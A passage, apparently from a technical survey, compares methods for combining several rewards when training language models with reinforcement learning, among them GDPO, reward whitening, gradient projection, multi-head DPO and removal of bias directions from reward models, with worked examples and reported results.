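GRPO also loses information when it turns rewards into advantages. In the GDPO paper from January 2026, Liu and colleagues consider a group of two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the sample standard deviation is 1.41, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the totals.

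GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them.

| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Neither reward | Both rewards | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One reward | Both rewards | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GDPO then normalizes the summed advantages over the whole training batch, which keeps their overall size stable however many rewards there are. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that earns both rewards, when the other response earns neither, should get a stronger update than one that earns a single reward. That is reasonable, but GRPO would lose the same information even with a single reward that takes values of 0, 1 and 2, because it always discards the size of the gap in a group of two.

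The problem specific to sums, as described earlier, is that GRPO can't distinguish responses in the same group with equal totals. Ye and colleagues also prove that normalizing each objective separately generally distinguishes them. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 1 and 0 for format. The totals are 2, 2 and 0, so GRPO gives the first two the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO, which normalizes each objective separately, gives them 0.42 and 1.15.

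GDPO favors the second response here, which is less correct but better formatted, because format scores vary less in this group and dividing by their smaller standard deviation magnifies them relative to the correctness scores. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows more generally that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group. It therefore trains toward a different objective from the original weighted sum. If the developer meant a point of correctness to be worth a point of format, it was right to treat the first two responses equally.

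Normalizing each reward separately still hides some trade-offs, as an earlier example showed, and it doesn't prevent the decline in safety in the three-objective example. The scores in that example already have a variance of 1, so if their correlations hold within each prompt's group, safety's covariance with the sum of normalized rewards is still −0.4.

### Results for GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they scored the correctness of calls from −3 to 3 and the format as 0 or 1. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. For code, the rewards depended on the share of tests passed, the length and, in some runs, whether the code had bugs. The table gives some of the main results, including those on hard competition problems from AIME.

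| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
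| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Taco (code), DeepSeek-R1-7B, two rewards | Tests passed | 28.1% | 45.1% | 48.4% |

The tool-calling figures are the most reliable because they are averages over five runs. On AIME, both methods made responses much shorter but less accurate than the untrained model's, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length reward but did not eliminate the loss. With three rewards for code, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

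A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which would preserve the difference between gaps of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with 0% correct format. When all of a group's responses are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up any difference in format. A likely reason for the failure is that, without the division, this difference stays small next to the correctness scores on other prompts.

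*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from GDPO. It compared GDPO with GRPO on four coding models trained with seven rewards, measuring how often their programs passed every test, averaged over four benchmarks. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. GDPO's advantage may depend on the rewards and the model, so a developer can't assume it will help without testing it.

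Liu and colleagues also found that lowering a reward's coefficient may have little effect. When they reduced the coefficient for length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses from DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly changed. It clearly rose only at 0.25. This may be because, under the covariance law, any positive coefficient adds to an objective's covariance with the total, so an easy objective can still reach its maximum, but more slowly.

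When Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Why a covariance goes stale

Correlations between objectives can change as the model starts to write different responses, as example A showed. By the covariance law, an objective that rose at first can then start to fall. Suppose safety starts with a correlation of −0.2 with both helpfulness and correctness. Its covariance with the equally weighted total is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so training raises it. The objectives may look compatible at this stage because many early responses are bad in every way. Once training has removed those responses, the remaining differences may mostly be trade-offs. If both correlations reach −0.7, the covariance becomes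 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and safety starts to fall.

GRPO would speed up that fall. As Hu and colleagues point out, the variance of the total includes the covariances between rewards, so negative correlations shrink the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In this example, the standard deviation drops from 1.84 to 1.18, so each point of difference in the total produces a 56% larger advantage.

Covariances also shrink when an objective stops improving. On the grade-school mathematics problems, Lu and Jiang found that accuracy's covariance with the total averaged 0.057 during the first 35 steps, while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90. The covariance averaged 0.009 afterward. A low covariance can therefore mean either that an objective has reached its ceiling or that the model now writes nearly the same poor response every time.

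The reward model may also become less reliable during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers fit a reward model to responses from the starting model, and that the language model's responses typically match those only for the first training step. Recomputing the covariance on new responses brings it up to date, but it still describes the reward model's scores, which may no longer reflect what people would prefer.

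### What to log during training

The combined score can rise while one objective collapses. In the XSum run, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 and conciseness from 1.000 to 0.944, but faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, so the total rose from 1.40 to 1.79. The model had learned to write four-token summaries, but a developer who logged only the total would have seen steady progress.

Plotting each objective separately on a fixed set of test prompts would have revealed the problem within ten steps. It would also show when an easy objective improves while a harder one gets worse. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

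Average scores can hide rare failures. After about 400 steps of one GRPO run, the longest responses in each batch became much longer, although the length reward stayed almost perfect. It helps to log extreme values and simple measurements, such as response length, alongside the scores.

Some developers check instead whether the objectives' gradients point in opposite directions. That check would have given little warning here, because Lu and Jiang found mostly non-negative cosines between gradients in models whose accuracy fell. *ORPG* (2026), which trains on usefulness and harmlessness, also reports positive average cosines through most of training for all four versions of its method, although some versions reached higher rewards than others.

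A developer can log the within-prompt covariance between each objective and the advantages with little extra computation, because the training run already produces both. A negative value can serve as an early warning, but the separate test scores are still needed to judge the run, since coverage on XSum collapsed with almost no negative covariances.

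## Do corrections for correlated or conflicting objectives work?

A developer who sees in a log that one objective is falling can try several published corrections. Most change the quantity they target, but fewer improve the trained model, and all of them still require someone to decide how much each objective should count. Whitening handles correlated rewards by transforming the scores before adding them. For conflicting objectives, some methods adjust the gradients and others give each objective its own output layer. A developer can also edit the reward model so that a quality such as length stops affecting the score.

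### Whitening correlated rewards

When two rewards rise and fall together, their sum counts the shared part twice. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye and colleagues try to undo this with a method called WAS-PO. They first rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let A be the list of rescaled rewards for a response, c the list of coefficients, and Σ the correlation matrix of the rewards (not the activation covariance, as before). Whitening computes

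z = Σ^(−1/2) A.

The components of z are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Many transformations would achieve this, but this one keeps each component as close as possible to its own reward, so we can still speak of a format component or a length component.

Because A = Σ^(1/2) z, the ordinary weighted sum equals

c·A = (Σ^(1/2) c)·z.

Applying c to the rewards therefore amounts to applying Σ^(1/2) c to the uncorrelated components. WAS-PO applies c to the components instead.

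Suppose accuracy has a coefficient of 1, format has 0.3, and their correlation is 0.6. Σ^(1/2) then has 0.949 on the diagonal and 0.316 elsewhere, so the plain sum gives the accuracy component a weight of 1.04 and the format component 0.60. Format's weight relative to accuracy is therefore 0.58, almost twice the chosen 0.3. Olaleye and colleagues measured the correlations between rewards while training a model to call software tools. At those correlations, the effective weights were 9.6° from the chosen ones with two rewards, 16.0° with three and 20.7° with four.

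### What is a coefficient supposed to weight?

Whether those angles are errors depends on what the developer meant by the coefficients, and the paper gives three readings. In the first, the coefficients apply to the rewards themselves, so if a developer has decided that a point of accuracy is worth about three points of format, the plain weighted sum is right even if the two are correlated.

In the second reading, the coefficients apply to the uncorrelated components, which requires whitening. Olaleye and colleagues adopt this reading because they think a coefficient of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length is correlated with accuracy.

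In the third reading, the coefficients specify each reward's covariance with the total, which requires the weights Σ^(−1) c. The paper doesn't pursue this reading, but the covariance law implies that if Σ describes responses to the same prompt, each rescaled reward would at first rise in proportion to its coefficient.

The table shows all three for the same example, listing accuracy first and format second.

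| Coefficients apply to | Resulting weights on the rewards | Covariances with the total |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards themselves | 1, 0.3 | 1.18, 0.90 |
| The uncorrelated components | 1.07, −0.04 | 1.04, 0.60 |
| The covariances | 1.28, −0.47 | 1, 0.3 |

Measuring the correlations cannot show which row is correct. Whitening recovers the distinction between what two rewards share and what is specific to each, which the sum loses. The developer still has to choose the coefficients and decide which of these quantities they describe.

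### When whitening reverses an objective

In the second row, the developer asked for 0.3 on format and got −0.04. To see why, let the coefficients be a and b, with a > b > 0, and let ρ be the correlation. The vector (a, b) is the sum of (a + b)/2 times (1, 1) and (a − b)/2 times (1, −1). These two directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, with eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Whitening divides each part by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the lighter reward ends up with a weight of

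(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

The second term grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The weight is negative when

(a − b)²(1 + ρ) > (a + b)²(1 − ρ).

Collecting the terms in ρ gives 2ρ(a² + b²) > 4ab, or

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

With coefficients of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55. With 1.0 and 0.5, it is 0.80. With equal coefficients, it is 1, so no reversal occurs.

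Learned reward models could easily cross this threshold. Nvidia's 340B model has coefficients of 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.74 for correctness, which gives a threshold of 0.70. Annotators' ratings of the two have a correlation of 0.94. If the model's scores were as correlated as these ratings, whitening the two objectives would give helpfulness a weight of about −0.52.

Olaleye and colleagues observed a reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, with reward coefficients of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. An answer could earn the format reward only if it was correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. At that correlation, the corrected weights are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81.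 With GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, both rewards reached 0.86.

A negative weight doesn't always make a reward fall. Over the whole batch, the format reward had a positive covariance with the whitened total, 0.98 × 2.94 − 2.01 = 0.87. But the covariance law applies to responses to the same prompt. When all the sampled answers to a question were correct, only format varied, so the negative weight gave unformatted answers the higher totals. This probably explains the decline, and a batch-level covariance check would not have predicted it.

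Olaleye and colleagues suggest setting negative weights to zero, or turning whitening off when a reversed reward keeps falling, but they don't test either safeguard. They also recommend merging near-duplicate rewards. They ran no experiments with safety rewards, but they advise against whitening a safety reward unless its weight can't go below zero.

### Did whitening improve the trained model?

The tool-calling experiments began with rewards for accuracy and format, then added length, then structure, with coefficients of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The training reward is the weighted total averaged over 500 steps. Its maximum depends on the number of rewards, so values can be compared only within a row.

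| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by almost 4% on average, but a lower one in all seven runs with two rewards. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was never higher than GDPO's, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower, although that figure comes from only two runs. Olaleye and colleagues therefore don't recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

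The gain in training reward isn't clear evidence for whitening either. WAS-PO also normalizes rewards over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and only the two-reward setting has a control that separates this change from whitening. The gain also can't come from applying the intended coefficients, because the training reward is the plain weighted sum and WAS-PO weights the rewards differently. With three rewards, for example, it gave length a weight of about −0.15. Most of the four-reward gain came from the format, length and structure rewards, which a response could earn only if its accuracy score was above zero. With WAS-PO, 87% of responses met this condition, compared with 83% for GDPO.

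### Whitening in RDPO and GEOMA

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan describe RDPO, a method they used to train the company's LongCat-Flash model. RDPO first sorts the scores for each prompt, compresses large gaps between neighboring scores, and maps the results onto a normal distribution, so that one outlying response can't dominate the update. It then whitens the rewards that belong to the same task and adds them with equal coefficients.

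The training mixture had four tasks. Mathematics used correctness and length, coding used a code score and length, instruction-following used a rule-based check and a rubric, and writing used length, a rubric and a learned reward model.

For the three tasks with two rewards, whitening hardly affects the trade-off between the rewards, such as correctness and length in mathematics. With equal coefficients and equal variances, Σ^(−1/2) multiplies both rewards by the same factor, 1/√(1 + ρ), so their balance stays the same. A correlation of 0.6 shrinks every advantage on that task to 79% of its size, and a correlation of −0.5 enlarges it by 41%. This changes how much mathematics counts relative to the other tasks in the batch. Whitening can change the balance within a task only for writing, which has three rewards.

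Bai and colleagues tested whitening and the new normalization separately and together on a smaller model. On IFEval, GDPO scored 78.6, whitening alone 81.3, the new normalization alone 81.7, and both together 83.6. The combination was also best or tied for best on five other benchmarks. But on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, it scored 21.5, compared with 24.0 for GDPO and 30.1 before training. Writing is the only task where whitening could shift the balance between rewards, but whitening alone scored 25.2, above GDPO.

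On LongCat-Flash itself, the creative-writing result was reversed, with RDPO scoring 89.0 and GRPO 82.5. RDPO also led on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, 76.1 to 65.8, while results on reasoning and coding were mixed. GRPO does not whiten rewards or normalize each one separately, so these gains could come from either step. Giving every component of a task equal weight, as RDPO does, is still a value judgment.

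*GEOMA* (Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues) whitens the rewards and then replaces the sum with a rule that favors balanced results. One option is Nash welfare, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as the geometric mean. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks responses. But a geometric mean needs positive scores, and whitened scores are centered on zero, so they must be converted first. The choice of conversion matters because converting each score Z to e^Z makes the geometric mean rank responses exactly as the plain sum does.

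The other option is SoftMin. In the form that *RVPO* (2026) uses for M normalized rewards, it is

−(1/k) ln[(e^(−kZ_1) + … + e^(−kZ_M)) / M].

With k = 1, scores of 1 and −1 give −0.43, while two scores of 0 give 0. As k grows, the result approaches the lowest score.

Taking the minimum of whitened rewards can rank a worse response above a better one. Suppose two rewards have a correlation of 0.8. A response with rescaled rewards of 2 and 1 has whitened scores of 2.24 and 0, and one with rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 has whitened scores of 0.37 and 0.37. A strict minimum ranks the second response higher, although it is worse on both rewards. SoftMin also ranks it higher at k = 3, but not at k = 1.

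Gupta and colleagues report that GEOMA was on average 1.5% more accurate than GDPO on mathematics, and was 1.5 times as token-efficient. The two methods differ in both whitening and the rule for combining scores, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. A developer who uses GEOMA also has to decide how heavily to weight a gain on the worst component relative to a gain on another.

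### Adjusting gradients that conflict

Methods for conflicting objectives often work on each objective's gradient, g_i, which is the direction in the language model's parameters that raises that objective fastest. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (3, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Their sum is (2.2, 0.6). The dot product of this sum with the safety gradient is −1.4, so a small step along the sum lowers safety.

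*ORPG*, by Fang, Zhao and colleagues, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g_1·g_2 is negative, it replaces g_1 with

g_1 − (g_1·g_2 / ‖g_2‖²) g_2,

which is orthogonal to g_2. When the objectives have equal standing, it treats g_2 in the same way and adds the two results. When one objective has priority, it leaves that gradient alone and projects only the other.

A different approach is to find a direction that improves every objective. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless this gradient is zero, a small enough step along it improves all the objectives.

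The table shows each objective's rate of change along the direction that each rule produces from the two example gradients, for a step of standard length.

| Rule | Update | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2.20, 0.60) | 2.89 | −0.61 |
| Projection, equal standing | (1.08, 2.04) | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| Projection, safety first | (0.28, 2.04) | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MGDA | (0.07, 0.46) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

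Three of the four updates improve both objectives, but at very different rates. Computing separate gradients exposes a conflict that a combined reward would hide, but how the conflict is resolved depends on the rule chosen. If the two gradients had the same length, a projection that treats both objectives equally would point in the same direction as the plain sum, with a longer step.

### What gradient methods achieved

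Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on usefulness and harmlessness. Besides projection, *ORPG* rebalances gradients that already agree. It mixes their sum with a second sum that replaces each gradient's length with its square root, so lengths of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1. The scores below are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
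| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| With projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| With balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| With both (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Nearly all the improvement over the plain sum came from balancing. In the runs with projection only, the gradients never conflicted, so projection never changed an update, and the small lead over the plain sum must be random variation. In the full method, projection changed 6.5% of updates. The same two reward models produced both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so the trained model may partly have learned to exploit them.

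In mathematics, where correctness had priority over a length limit, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy with an average of 2,554 tokens per response. The untrained model scored 65.5% with 3,165 tokens, and GRPO scored 60.7% with 1,568. But a plain sum of separate gradients reached 66.0%, so most of ORPG's lead over GRPO must come from something else in the setup. One likely cause is that Fang and colleagues compared lengths only among correct answers, so wrong answers gained nothing from being short.

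*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) adapts MGDA to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a reward model. Standard MGDA can stall when one objective is nearly solved, because that objective's gradient is very small and gets almost all the weight. To avoid this, *MGDA-Decoupled* divides each gradient by its objective's loss when choosing the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

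With this change, MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse does not always hold. Suppose the gradients divided by their losses are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the losses are 4 and 1. The rule gives each objective a coefficient of 0.5. The original gradients are (4, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), so the update is (1.6, 0.3). Its dot product with the second gradient is −1.1, so the second objective gets worse. The guarantee still holds when the losses are equal, as they are at the start of DPO training.

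Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using UltraFeedback ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the best-rated ones in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 4.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On the four separate objectives, the Gemma model beat the version trained with equal coefficients by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

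They suggest that the gains might be larger for objectives that conflict more than honesty and truthfulness, which often agree. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* gives some reason to doubt this. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 mathematics runs on its Qwen2.5 models, so it must have fallen in at least six of the eight runs that combined gradients.

MGDA also doesn't require the developer to set coefficients, but the choice of trade-off between objectives is still a value judgment. The algorithm can stop wherever no direction improves every objective, and many different trade-offs meet that condition. The trade-off it reaches depends on the model's starting point and on how the algorithm scales the gradients.

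### A separate output head for each objective

Another way to handle conflict is to postpone the trade-off until someone uses the model. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with MAH-DPO, which gives a language model several output heads on one shared network. An output head turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, unlike a reward head. Each head trains only on preference pairs for its own objective, while the shared network learns from all of them. The user then picks one head or a weighted average of the heads' scores.

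The main test of conflict used UltraFeedback pairs where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed. Learned reward models scored the responses.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head, pooled preferences | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Averaged separate models | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
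| MAH-DPO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| MAH-DPO, both heads equally | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling the preferences did great damage, which separate heads avoided. MODPO, which adds weighted objectives to the DPO loss, did almost as well as separate heads, and so did averaging the parameters of models trained on each objective alone. All three methods keep track of which objective each preference belongs to.

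The collapse of the single head is also suspicious. If the same pair appears with opposite labels, the combined loss is lowest when the model favors neither response more than it did before training, so contradictory labels alone should leave the model near its starting point, not far below it. Training may have become unstable, and other settings might have given a better baseline.

The heads behaved as intended, but switching from one to the other changed helpfulness by only 0.015 and honesty by 0.010. That gives little control to a user who cares much more about one objective. Shen and colleagues found that using two heads instead of one added modest overhead, with 13% more delay and 7% more memory.

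MAH-DPO keeps the preferences separate and lets users change the trade-off without retraining. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the shared network was itself trained with fixed weights on the objectives, which were equal here. Because the output heads are linear, any fixed set of user weights combines them into a single head, just as fixed coefficients combine several reward heads into one.

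### Removing an unwanted direction from a reward model

The methods so far combine objectives that a developer wants. Null-space projection instead removes the influence of a quality that shouldn't affect the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied it to five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model built on DeBERTa. They compute a concept direction p of length 1, for example from long and short correct answers to the same questions, and replace the hidden state h with

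h − α(p·h)p.

At α = 1, this removes the entire component along p. For a linear head with weight vector w, this is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w·p)p, which is orthogonal to p. ArmoRM's verbosity correction is instead designed to make the correlation between scores zero, which orthogonality doesn't guarantee.

The DeBERTa model was biased toward long answers, while several newer models penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Projection reduced both biases. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, it cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

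The correction also worked in best-of-n sampling, where Fein and colleagues measured the correlation among 64 responses to the same prompt. The average absolute correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on grade-school mathematics. The selected mathematics answers became slightly more accurate, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Projection also reduced the models' bias against expressions of uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing the uncertainty direction recovered some of the loss. Projection also reduced the effect of answer order in three of the five models.

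The strength of the projection (α) matters when the direction carries useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred "high confidence" labels on questions they answered correctly. For one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For a similar model built on Llama, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

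Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all of them combined. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the observed drop of 0.8 points is more informative than the test result.

After projection, differences along p no longer obscure how the reward model compares two responses in other ways. Projecting out p is a value judgment that the quality it represents should never count. This is easy to defend for an answer's position in a list, but harder for length, since some users want detail and others want a short reply.

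When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had chosen the right answer without the suggestion. Removing an agreement direction couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Agreement may still have a linear direction, but the bias depends on both agreement and whether the user is right, so subtracting a fixed amount of agreement affects right and wrong users alike.

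Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models in the same category. The correlation between reward and style averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They think the difficulty arises because style is mixed with content in ways that vary by prompt, so a single direction can't capture it.
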